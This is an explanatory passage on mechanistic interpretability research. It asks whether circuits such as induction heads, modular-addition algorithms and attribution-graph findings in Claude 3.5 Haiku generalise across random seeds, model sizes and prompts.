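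In-context learning, measured by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, appeared abruptly during training. The difference in prediction error was less than 0.15 nats before a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and then stayed roughly constant. Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change occurred in ordinary one-layer models.

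Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They altered the architecture so that each head could match on the preceding token as well as the current one, which lets a single layer do what normally takes the two-head circuit. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The researchers also ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

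They were careful to say that the evidence was weaker for larger models, and rated it as follows.

| Models | Evidence that induction heads contribute | Evidence that they account for most in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention layers only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, from correlation and known mechanism | Medium, from correlation |

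Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the large models. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each model's training, so the two changes could have coincided less closely than they seemed to. They suggested that the changes might share a cause, because the models may have learned at that point to combine the work of different layers. This would make many circuits possible at once, including some too large for small models.

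"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy. One head passed the test for induction on random tokens and, in translated sentences, also attended to the other language's equivalent of the next word. This example shows that an induction head in a large model can take part in translation, but not how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

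With 34 models, the work resembles a group study, but Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once. A difference between two models could therefore have come from their size or their random seed. Models trained on the same data also saw the same examples in the same order, so they were not independent. The researchers partly addressed this by training another set of small models only on books, and the same abrupt change appeared in those.

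One exception was a six-layer model in which removing one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others. The researchers could not explain this. They also saw evidence that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, can produce the same continuation of a sequence with a different circuit. In the "pen lamp frog pen" example, an earlier head would pass on the position of the first "pen", which is 1, and the induction head would then attend to position 2.

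### A rival explanation for learning from examples

The term "in-context learning" now more commonly refers to few-shot learning, in which a user gives the model a few solved examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and then a new word to pair in the same way. Many researchers assumed that induction heads were responsible for this too.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a set of examples so that the examples no longer revealed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples of the same task. If this made the right answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

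One study compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, taking the 2% of heads that scored highest on each measure. In seven models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The two scores were still related, since function vector heads typically scored higher for induction than 90% to 95% of all heads in their model.

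When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. But some of the removed heads also carried task information, which created a problem like the one in Broca's area. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablation while sparing the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did little more damage than removing random ones. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy. Unlike the researchers who studied strokes, Yin and Steinhardt could produce both kinds of damage in every model.

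Olsson and colleagues may still be right about their own measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. When Yin and Steinhardt used it, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues saw in small models, though the two teams used different models and removed different sets of heads.

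The comparison is also slightly uneven because Yin and Steinhardt chose function vector heads for their effect on few-shot tasks and induction heads for their attention to random tokens. This makes it less surprising that function vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by selecting heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others.

In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but the gap in favour of function vector heads widened as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt count this as evidence against strong versions of the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn the same circuits. It is also a reason to be cautious about inferring what matters in a large model from a small one, even one that is well understood.

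Induction heads may still help few-shot learning to develop. In seven models from Pythia, a family of open models trained for comparison, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to improve. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many had earlier behaved like induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no function vector heads become induction heads. They speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. To test this, researchers would have to prevent induction heads from forming during training and see whether function vector heads still developed.

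In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues compared several circuits across training and across Pythia models of different sizes. Trott (2025) reports in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the circuits developed in fairly similar ways in models of different sizes. Hu and colleagues add that the algorithms stayed relatively consistent even when the heads carrying them out changed. A circuit can work the same way in two models and still matter more to one of them, so these findings don't necessarily conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's result.

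### Previous-token heads in 36 model instances

Comparing one small model with one large model cannot show how much models of the same size differ from each other. Trott, a cognitive scientist, therefore studied Pythia models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine random seeds for each size. All 36 models were trained on the same data.

He looked for previous-token heads, the kind that supplies information to an induction head. He chose them because they are simple, plausibly useful for predicting text and likely to form even in small models. He ran each instance on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, at 16 checkpoints saved during training. For every head he calculated

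score = average attention from each token to the token just before it

leaving out the first token, which has nothing before it. A head with a score of 0.8 gives 80% of its attention to the preceding token on average. For each instance and checkpoint, Trott recorded the highest score of any head.

The scores began to rise sharply around step 1,000 in models of every size, after roughly 2 billion tokens, or less than 1% of training. A single curve fitted to all 36 instances accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Trott also correlated the training curves of every pair of instances. The average correlation was 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

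A correlation measures how closely two curves match in shape and timing, but not in height. If one model's scores were half of another's at every checkpoint, the correlation would still be 1. It is fairly sensitive to timing, though. If two models each jumped from zero to full strength in a single step, one at the twelfth of 16 checkpoints and the other at the thirteenth, their correlation would be 0.86. Real curves rise more gradually, so a delay lowers the correlation less, but an average of 0.99 still indicates that models of the same size trained from different seeds developed these heads at nearly the same time.

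In larger models, previous-token heads appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher scores, though the correlations partly hide these differences. Trott had nine instances of each size, so he could show that the differences were larger than variation between seeds would explain. He also found that curves from different sizes matched better when both models were large. That result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because the analysis treated 630 pairs as independent observations although they came from only 36 instances.

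The position of the heads was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across the four sizes, these heads tended to be near the middle of the model, and later layers gave less attention to the previous token on average, but Trott found no fixed location. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. Averaging the score of the first head in layer 3 over nine seeds would therefore have blurred the result, much as averaging over brains blurred the regions in the motor cortex. Trott instead found the strongest head in each instance separately.

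An average correlation of 0.99 makes it unlikely that any seed failed to develop a previous-token head. But even if all nine random seeds developed one, up to 28% of instances of a given size could still lack one, by the formula used earlier for hidden exceptions. The results also cover only one family of models trained on one dataset. The largest of these models was about 30 times smaller than the largest that Olsson and colleagues studied.

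### Five ways in which circuits can match

To say that a circuit recurs in another model, a researcher has to decide what counts as the same circuit. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence, partly inspired by how neurophysiologists classify cells. The table gives his assessment of induction heads, based on earlier research, and his findings on previous-token heads.

| Correspondence | What matches | Induction heads | Previous-token heads |
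|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the circuit does | Present in models of various sizes | Not tested |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | Similar | Very similar |
| Positional | Its absolute or relative depth in the model | Similar relative depth | Variable |
| Relational | How it connects to other parts | Paired with a previous-token head | Not tested |
| Configurational | Its region or shape in the space of weights or activity | Not assessed | Not tested |

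Trott considers function the only strictly necessary correspondence. The others describe how similar two circuits are, and agreement on several of them makes it more convincing that the circuits are the same. GPT-2's alternative route shows why it helps to distinguish between these correspondences. Its induction heads do the same job as those in the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, but they depend on the earlier head for a different kind of information. Saying that "both models have induction heads" would therefore describe their behaviour correctly but be misleading about the mechanism.

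Trott acknowledges that he measured where the heads directed their attention, not what they contributed to the model's predictions. This gap matters because, in Elhage and colleagues' formula, attention determines only where a head takes its information from. Two heads could both attend to the previous token and copy different things from it, or a later layer could make no use of what one of them adds. Trott's experiment therefore supports a general claim about when a pattern of attention develops. Extending that claim to function would require ablating the heads in models trained from many seeds and checking that the same abilities suffer, including the ability to continue a repeated sequence.

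Seeds matter for researchers' tools as well as for the models. Many researchers now study models with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activity down into features that people can interpret. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features could change between independently trained autoencoders, while the wider subspaces they occupied (sets of directions in the model's activity) were reproducible. A feature that appears in only one autoencoder may therefore reflect that autoencoder's training more than the language model.

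Hu and colleagues recommend looking for the level of description at which a finding stays the same across seeds and other conditions. If a particular head changes but the algorithm does not, the general claim should be about the algorithm. In Mehrer and colleagues' vision networks, for example, the arrangement of categories was much more stable than that of individual images. But an algorithm can vary too, as it does in networks trained on a simple form of arithmetic.

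## Modular addition, a task that networks solve in different ways

Modular addition is addition in which the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12), because dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

Researchers often use modular addition to study how networks compute, because a very small network can learn it and every possible sum fits in a table. In 2023 one team worked out in detail how a particular network did the task, and other researchers then looked for the same method in more networks.

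### How one network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until roughly the 10,000th pass through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

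The network represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds the angles. It stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and combines them by two rules from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The cosine and sine are 0.50 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3. The rules give

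cos(A + B) = 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = −0.87 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

These are the coordinates of the point at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and this one. The correct answer gets 1, the highest possible score.

But the hours on either side get 0.87, and on a circle with 113 numbers the nearest wrong answers would get more than 0.99. The network separates the right answer from its neighbours by using several circles with different frequencies. At frequency 5, for example, each hour on the clock covers 150 degrees instead of 30, so neighbouring hours are far apart. The table shows the combined scores from two frequencies for 10 + 3.

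| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The best wrong answer now gets half the score of the correct one, instead of 87% of it.

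The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of 56 possible frequencies. Several tests supported their account. The network scores 113 possible answers for each pair of inputs, and a formula with one term per frequency explained 95% of the variation across all 1.4 million or so scores. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely followed a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while keeping only those five reduced its already tiny error by 70%. Each of the five was therefore necessary for good performance, and together they were sufficient.

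The team also trained four networks with other random seeds. All four added angles in the same way, but with different frequencies.

| Network | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Original | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency appears in more than two of the five networks. Averaging the strength of each frequency over all five would have suggested a network that relies weakly on 17 frequencies, which none of them does. The method looked general and also applied when the team varied the number of layers, the share of pairs in the training data and the modulus.

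### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a modulus of 59 to compare an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it always gave both inputs equal weight. The ordinary transformer added angles, as Nanda's had, which they named the clock algorithm. This algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which variable attention makes possible. The constant-attention network used a different method. It also placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

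The midpoint between 10 and 3 on a clock face has coordinates 0.25 and 0.07, so it lies at 15 degrees as seen from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices of the circle, which is why the method is called the pizza algorithm. To find the right slice, the network needs only absolute values, which its neurons can easily compute.

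The scores differ from those of the clock algorithm by one factor:

pizza score = |cos((A − B) / 2)| × clock score

For 12 and 1, which are close together, this factor is 0.97. For 10 and 3 it is 0.26, and for opposite hours, such as 2 and 8, it is zero because their midpoint is the centre of the clock. A network can compensate by combining several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 91% when they kept three.

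"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measures to tell which algorithm a network uses. Distance irrelevance runs from 0 to 1, and is low if the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the inputs are, as it does in the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 in the constant-attention network and 0.85 in the ordinary one. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the representation of either input has the same effect on the output, as it should when a network averages them. It was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

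The researchers also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and fitted both formulas to its scores. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock algorithm might have mistaken the 75% for reasonable evidence that the network used it.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many more transformers, varying the strength of attention, the width from 32 to 512 and the number of layers from one to four. They reported percentages but not the total number of networks. Among one-layer networks with circular representations, most used the pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the clock algorithm when it was strong. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock algorithm. Some networks appeared to combine the two. After several attempts, the team also found a very wide transformer with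 ordinary attention that used the pizza algorithm, so the type of attention does not determine which algorithm a network will learn.

Only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular representations, and among deeper networks the figure was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Part of the difference may arise because Zhong and colleagues counted a representation as circular only if it scored at least 99.5% for circularity. The percentages also depend on which mix of designs they trained, so they do not estimate how common circles are in networks generally.

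These results do not show that Nanda and colleagues were wrong about their own network. Their five networks all agreed, but five were too few to rule out exceptions even within the same setup, since that result is consistent with up to 45% of such networks being different. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm mainly when they changed the setup, and training the original network with more random seeds would not have tested those changes.

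### From clocks to rearrangements

Modular addition is one of a large family of tasks in which a network predicts the result of combining two elements of a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, where each element has an inverse that undoes it. The main example in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) is the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as a single rearrangement, which the network has to predict.

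In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all such groups. The network represents each element as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the algorithm adds angles.

A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, known as representations. For rearrangements of five objects, the simplest useful representation is the sign, a single number that is +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd rearrangements in a row make an even one, just as −1 times −1 is +1. The sign narrows the answer down to 60 of the 120 possibilities. The standard representation, which uses four-by-four matrices, distinguishes all 120.

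Chughtai and colleagues first studied one network in detail, then trained 56 more, using four seeds for each combination of seven groups and two architectures. To measure how alike the networks were, they calculated how much of the variation inside each one the predicted matrices explained. The averages for each group and architecture were at least 93% for the weights leading into and out of the network, and between 84% and 96% for the neurons in between. In ablations, removing the predicted components from the output made the networks worse than guessing, while keeping only those components usually left the error small.

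The transformers' average error was thousands of times higher for two of the seven groups than for the other five. The averages do not show whether all four seeds did worse or only one.

The choice of representations varied a great deal. Another 50 networks were trained to rearrange five objects, with only the seed changed. Most learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard, but some learned more or different ones. None learned the largest representation, which has six rows and columns, though up to 6% of such networks could still use it, according to the formula for hidden exceptions.

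Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results supported weak universality, in which networks share general principles, but not strong universality, in which networks learn the same features and circuits. They wrote that "interpreting a single network is insufficient for understanding behavior across networks."

### Disputes over a shared algorithm

Even the general principle was soon disputed. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered networks that rearranged five or six objects and reported a different algorithm. In their account, the networks sort rearrangements into cosets, equal-sized sets that come from a smaller group inside the larger one. With five objects, the 24 rearrangements that move the fifth object to second place form a coset. A network can find the answer by identifying several cosets that contain it, if only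 one rearrangement belongs to all of them.

Chughtai and colleagues' tests do not easily distinguish between these accounts. The standard representation also contains information about where each object goes, so a network that uses cosets could score well on the tests' measures of explained variation.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts left much of the networks' structure unexplained, and proposes one that combines them. It tests the combined account by using it to prove that a particular network must reach a certain accuracy. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks for which they failed did not fit the account.

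McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, claim that a single, more abstract algorithm covers the known variants. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. On a clock face, the answer to 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so it must be 1, 5 or 9. Only 1 is in both sets.

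This exact method cannot work for 59 or 113 because they are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore propose that networks use approximate cosets, which are sets of answers that lie close together on a circle of a given frequency. In the clock example, the answers with positive scores at frequency 1 are 11, 12, 1, 2 and 3. Those at frequency 5 are 1, 3, 6, 8 and 11. The numbers 1, 3 and 11 are in both sets, and 1 has the highest total score. On this view, clock and pizza are two ways to carry out the same general procedure.

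McCracken and colleagues tested ordinary MLPs and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers, different seeds, and prime and composite moduli. When they replaced the neurons' activity with the simple waves their theory predicts, the networks usually remained accurate. In the deeper layers of transformers, they had to allow a second kind of wave.

They had first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus was not prime. They broadened the idea after finding that networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that did not. Because they had changed the explanation to fit these results, it needed a new test. The broader version predicted that the number of frequencies would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and this agreed well with networks trained on a wide range of moduli. Their claim that the same kind of algorithm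 will appear for every group remains a conjecture. They did not train networks on other groups and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for rearrangements.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the two kinds of attention lead to different algorithms. They examined all the neurons for a given frequency together and compared the shapes formed by their activity across hundreds of circuits. They report that both kinds of transformer use equivalent representations. This contradicts Zhong and colleagues' interpretation, but part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm, since two networks can have similar internal shapes and still differ in how much their scores depend on the distance between the inputs. Several researchers worked on both 2025 papers, so independent confirmation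 would be valuable.

### Generality at different levels of description

A complete and correct account of how one network does modular addition can therefore be wrong about another network. Whether a finding generalises depends on how specifically a researcher describes it.

| Description of the network | Evidence | Where it fails or is untested |
|---|---|---|
| It uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Ablations in one network | Fails for the other four seeds |
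| It adds angles by multiplying sines and cosines | All five of Nanda and colleagues' seeds | Fails for pizza networks, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| It places numbers on circles | Clock and pizza networks | Fails for most of Zhong and colleagues' networks, by a strict test |
| It combines several approximate cosets | McCracken and colleagues' networks of different designs and depths | Untested for most groups |

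The broader descriptions apply to more networks but are less useful for predicting what each one will do. A researcher who knows only that a network combines approximate cosets can't tell which frequencies to remove to make it fail. If the researcher also knows that the network uses the pizza algorithm, they can predict that it will struggle with numbers on opposite sides of the circle when only one circle is left. Hu and colleagues point out that descriptions at several levels may each capture a different part of a mechanism, so the most general one need not replace the others.

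Caramazza had to assume that all healthy people share the same basic system. In trained networks, researchers can check the equivalent assumption directly. For modular addition, whether it held depended on the level at which researchers compared the networks, even though all the networks did the task almost perfectly.

These experiments do not show how often language models solve the same task in different ways. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and larger circuits to do much harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. A language model also has to do many tasks with the same weights, which could push different models towards the same solutions or let their solutions vary more.

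The task also suits the researchers' methods unusually well, because they can test every possible input and they know from the mathematics which structures to look for. Even so, much remains unexplained. McCracken and colleagues do not know why, in their experiments, a one-layer MLP typically uses a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, but only a handful if it also learns how to represent its inputs or has more layers.

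## Explaining one large language model

A commercial language model accepts almost any text, so researchers can't test it on every possible input as they can a model that does modular addition. Even someone who cares about only one deployed model needs to know whether a finding from one prompt (the text given to the model) holds for other prompts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of a single commercial model. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024.

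### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one predicted token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

Single neurons are often poor units for explaining a model because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using features instead of neurons. Each feature is active on relatively few texts, and many represent something people can recognise, such as Texas. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

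The researchers then run the model on the chosen prompt, record where its attention heads attend and hold that attention fixed. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, they add an error term to make up the difference, so that the two give the same answer. The effect of one active feature on another is now a simple product:

effect of A on B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

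The effects that reach B add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the parts that contribute little to the answer. Typically, a tenth of the features and other nodes remain, and they explain about 20% less of the behaviour. Finally, the researchers manually group features with related meanings.

The resulting graph describes the imitation rather than the model itself. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for a smaller research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. Even if their predictions always matched, the two could compute them differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the activity inside Haiku itself.

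### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might use a memorised link between the two cities, or it might first retrieve Texas and then its capital. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

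The researchers then suppressed or replaced groups of features in Haiku.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

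The first two rows amount to a double dissociation within one individual, for which a neuropsychologist would normally need two patients.

The last row is the strongest evidence that Haiku used an intermediate step. The researchers took the California features from a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced Sacramento. The researchers also substituted places that were not US states, which needed a stronger change to alter the answer.

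The experiments test the finer details of the graphs less well. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried the change at several layers and kept the layer where it had the largest effect. The intervention itself automatically produces some of the effects on intermediate features, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the answer. In a more systematic check, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between a graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the effect of ablating the first feature. Their predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

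### How often the method succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their examples "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The figure of a quarter describes the method rather than the model, because when a graph is uninformative, Haiku may lack a simple mechanism for that prompt or the method may be unable to detect one. The same uncertainty affects another of the researchers' examples, in which Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different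 line that ended in "habit".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems it investigated. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan its rhymes, or the transcoder may have had no feature for some of the planned words.

To test whether such features could control the ending more generally, the researchers activated the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. With a sample of 25, the true rate for poems of this kind could plausibly be between about 50% and 84%. The experiment shows that the features can determine the ending when researchers activate them, but not how often Haiku uses them without intervention.

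The method fails more predictably when a prediction depends mainly on attention. When a story about Aunt Sally breaks off at a later "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The induction heads described earlier make such predictions by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". The method takes attention as given, so an attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made "Sally" more likely. The research group OpenMOSS has since extended the method to cover attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers these extended graphs for a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B.

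### The Dallas circuit in other models

Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Haiku, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. They have to use other models, so a failure to replicate is hard to interpret. The original finding might be wrong, or the second model might work differently.

The Dallas example has replicated well so far. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in ordinary MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. According to *ADAG* (2026), they found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Because they used a different model and different units, the two-step route is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder. *ADAG* also notes that people had interpreted all these graphs by hand, and it runs an automated version of the analysis on a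 dataset of questions about capitals.

The Dallas circuit could therefore generalise to other models, to other prompts, or to both. Tracing the Dallas prompt in a second model tests whether the circuit recurs across models, much as training more seeds or sizes does. Tracing questions about other cities in Haiku tests whether one model uses the same circuit for other prompts. The circuit could pass one test and fail the other. For example, every model might use two steps for Dallas but rely on a memorised answer for a city that texts often mention together with its state capital.

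### Different prompts in the same model

Similar prompts can activate different features even when the model gives the same answer. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the transcoders got larger. Part of the difference between prompts may therefore come from the transcoders, which divide one general function into many narrow features.

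A feature can also be active without having much influence. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups that seemed to work in every language, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. Counting active features would therefore suggest that the languages shared more of the circuit than counting influential features would.

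Other findings also applied to text unexpectedly different from the original prompt. When Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph included a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in a list of scientific references, where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication. Adding the volume number, 36, to the year before the journal's founding, 1959, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

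Researchers usually decide what a feature or neuron means by reading the texts that activate it most, so the label depends on which texts they search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that a neuron in BERT could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one collection. The texts that activate a neuron most may share a theme because of what the collection contains, even if the neuron responds to something more complicated.

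Ameisen and colleagues made a related mistake with the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They first thought it represented any sum ending in 5, because such sums tended to follow when it was active in ordinary text. They corrected the label by testing all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums ending in 5 should be active on 1,000 of them, including 7 + 8, but one for numbers ending in 6 and 9, in either order, on only 200. They warn that such mistakes must be much more common in subjects less orderly than arithmetic, where nobody can list every case.

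### A group of prompts inside a single case

When researchers cannot test every prompt, they can test a random sample. Each prompt then corresponds to a person in a group study, and the formula for hidden exceptions applies to prompts. If the model uses a circuit on all 59 randomly chosen prompts of some kind, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that it does not use the circuit on at most 5% of such prompts. Because all the results come from one model, the conclusion applies only to that model.

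The researcher also has to decide which prompts to sample from. This is easy for state capitals, because someone can list the cities, but much harder for "requests that users make", which vary between users and change over time. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes a first step with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Another language model writes four or five variants of a prompt, keeping the sentence structure but changing the names. These variants can reveal a feature that responds only to Dallas, but they are too few and too alike to show how common a circuit is.

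Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made a sample of prompts part of the measurement itself. They studied another commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and wanted to find internal activity that disposes the model to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer they calculated

J = average over prompts and positions of (change in the final state ÷ small change at that layer)

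The final state is the list of numbers the model uses to produce its next token, and J is a table with one entry for each pairing of a number at one layer with a number at the other. The researchers could use this table to find the pattern of activity that tends to make each word in the model's vocabulary more likely. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table.

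Gurnee and colleagues wanted to measure the model's general disposition to produce a word. A single prompt mixes that disposition with how the model uses the concept in that particular text, so they averaged over 1,000 prompts. Opposite effects in different contexts could cancel out in the average, and the lens would miss them. They report that their main results did not depend on how many contexts they averaged over.

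They then tested the patterns by intervening on individual prompts, as Lindsey's team had done. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tests. While Sonnet was processing a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Sonnet answered "French", and when asked for the word for "hello", it answered "Bonjour". But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Sonnet depended on the pattern to answer the questions but not to continue the passage, so testing only one of these abilities would have given the wrong impression of what the pattern does.

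Anthropic invited the commentaries. One of them, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings in an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These checks make it less likely that the lens works only on Claude, although they cover only part of the original study.

### The "Lion King" neurons

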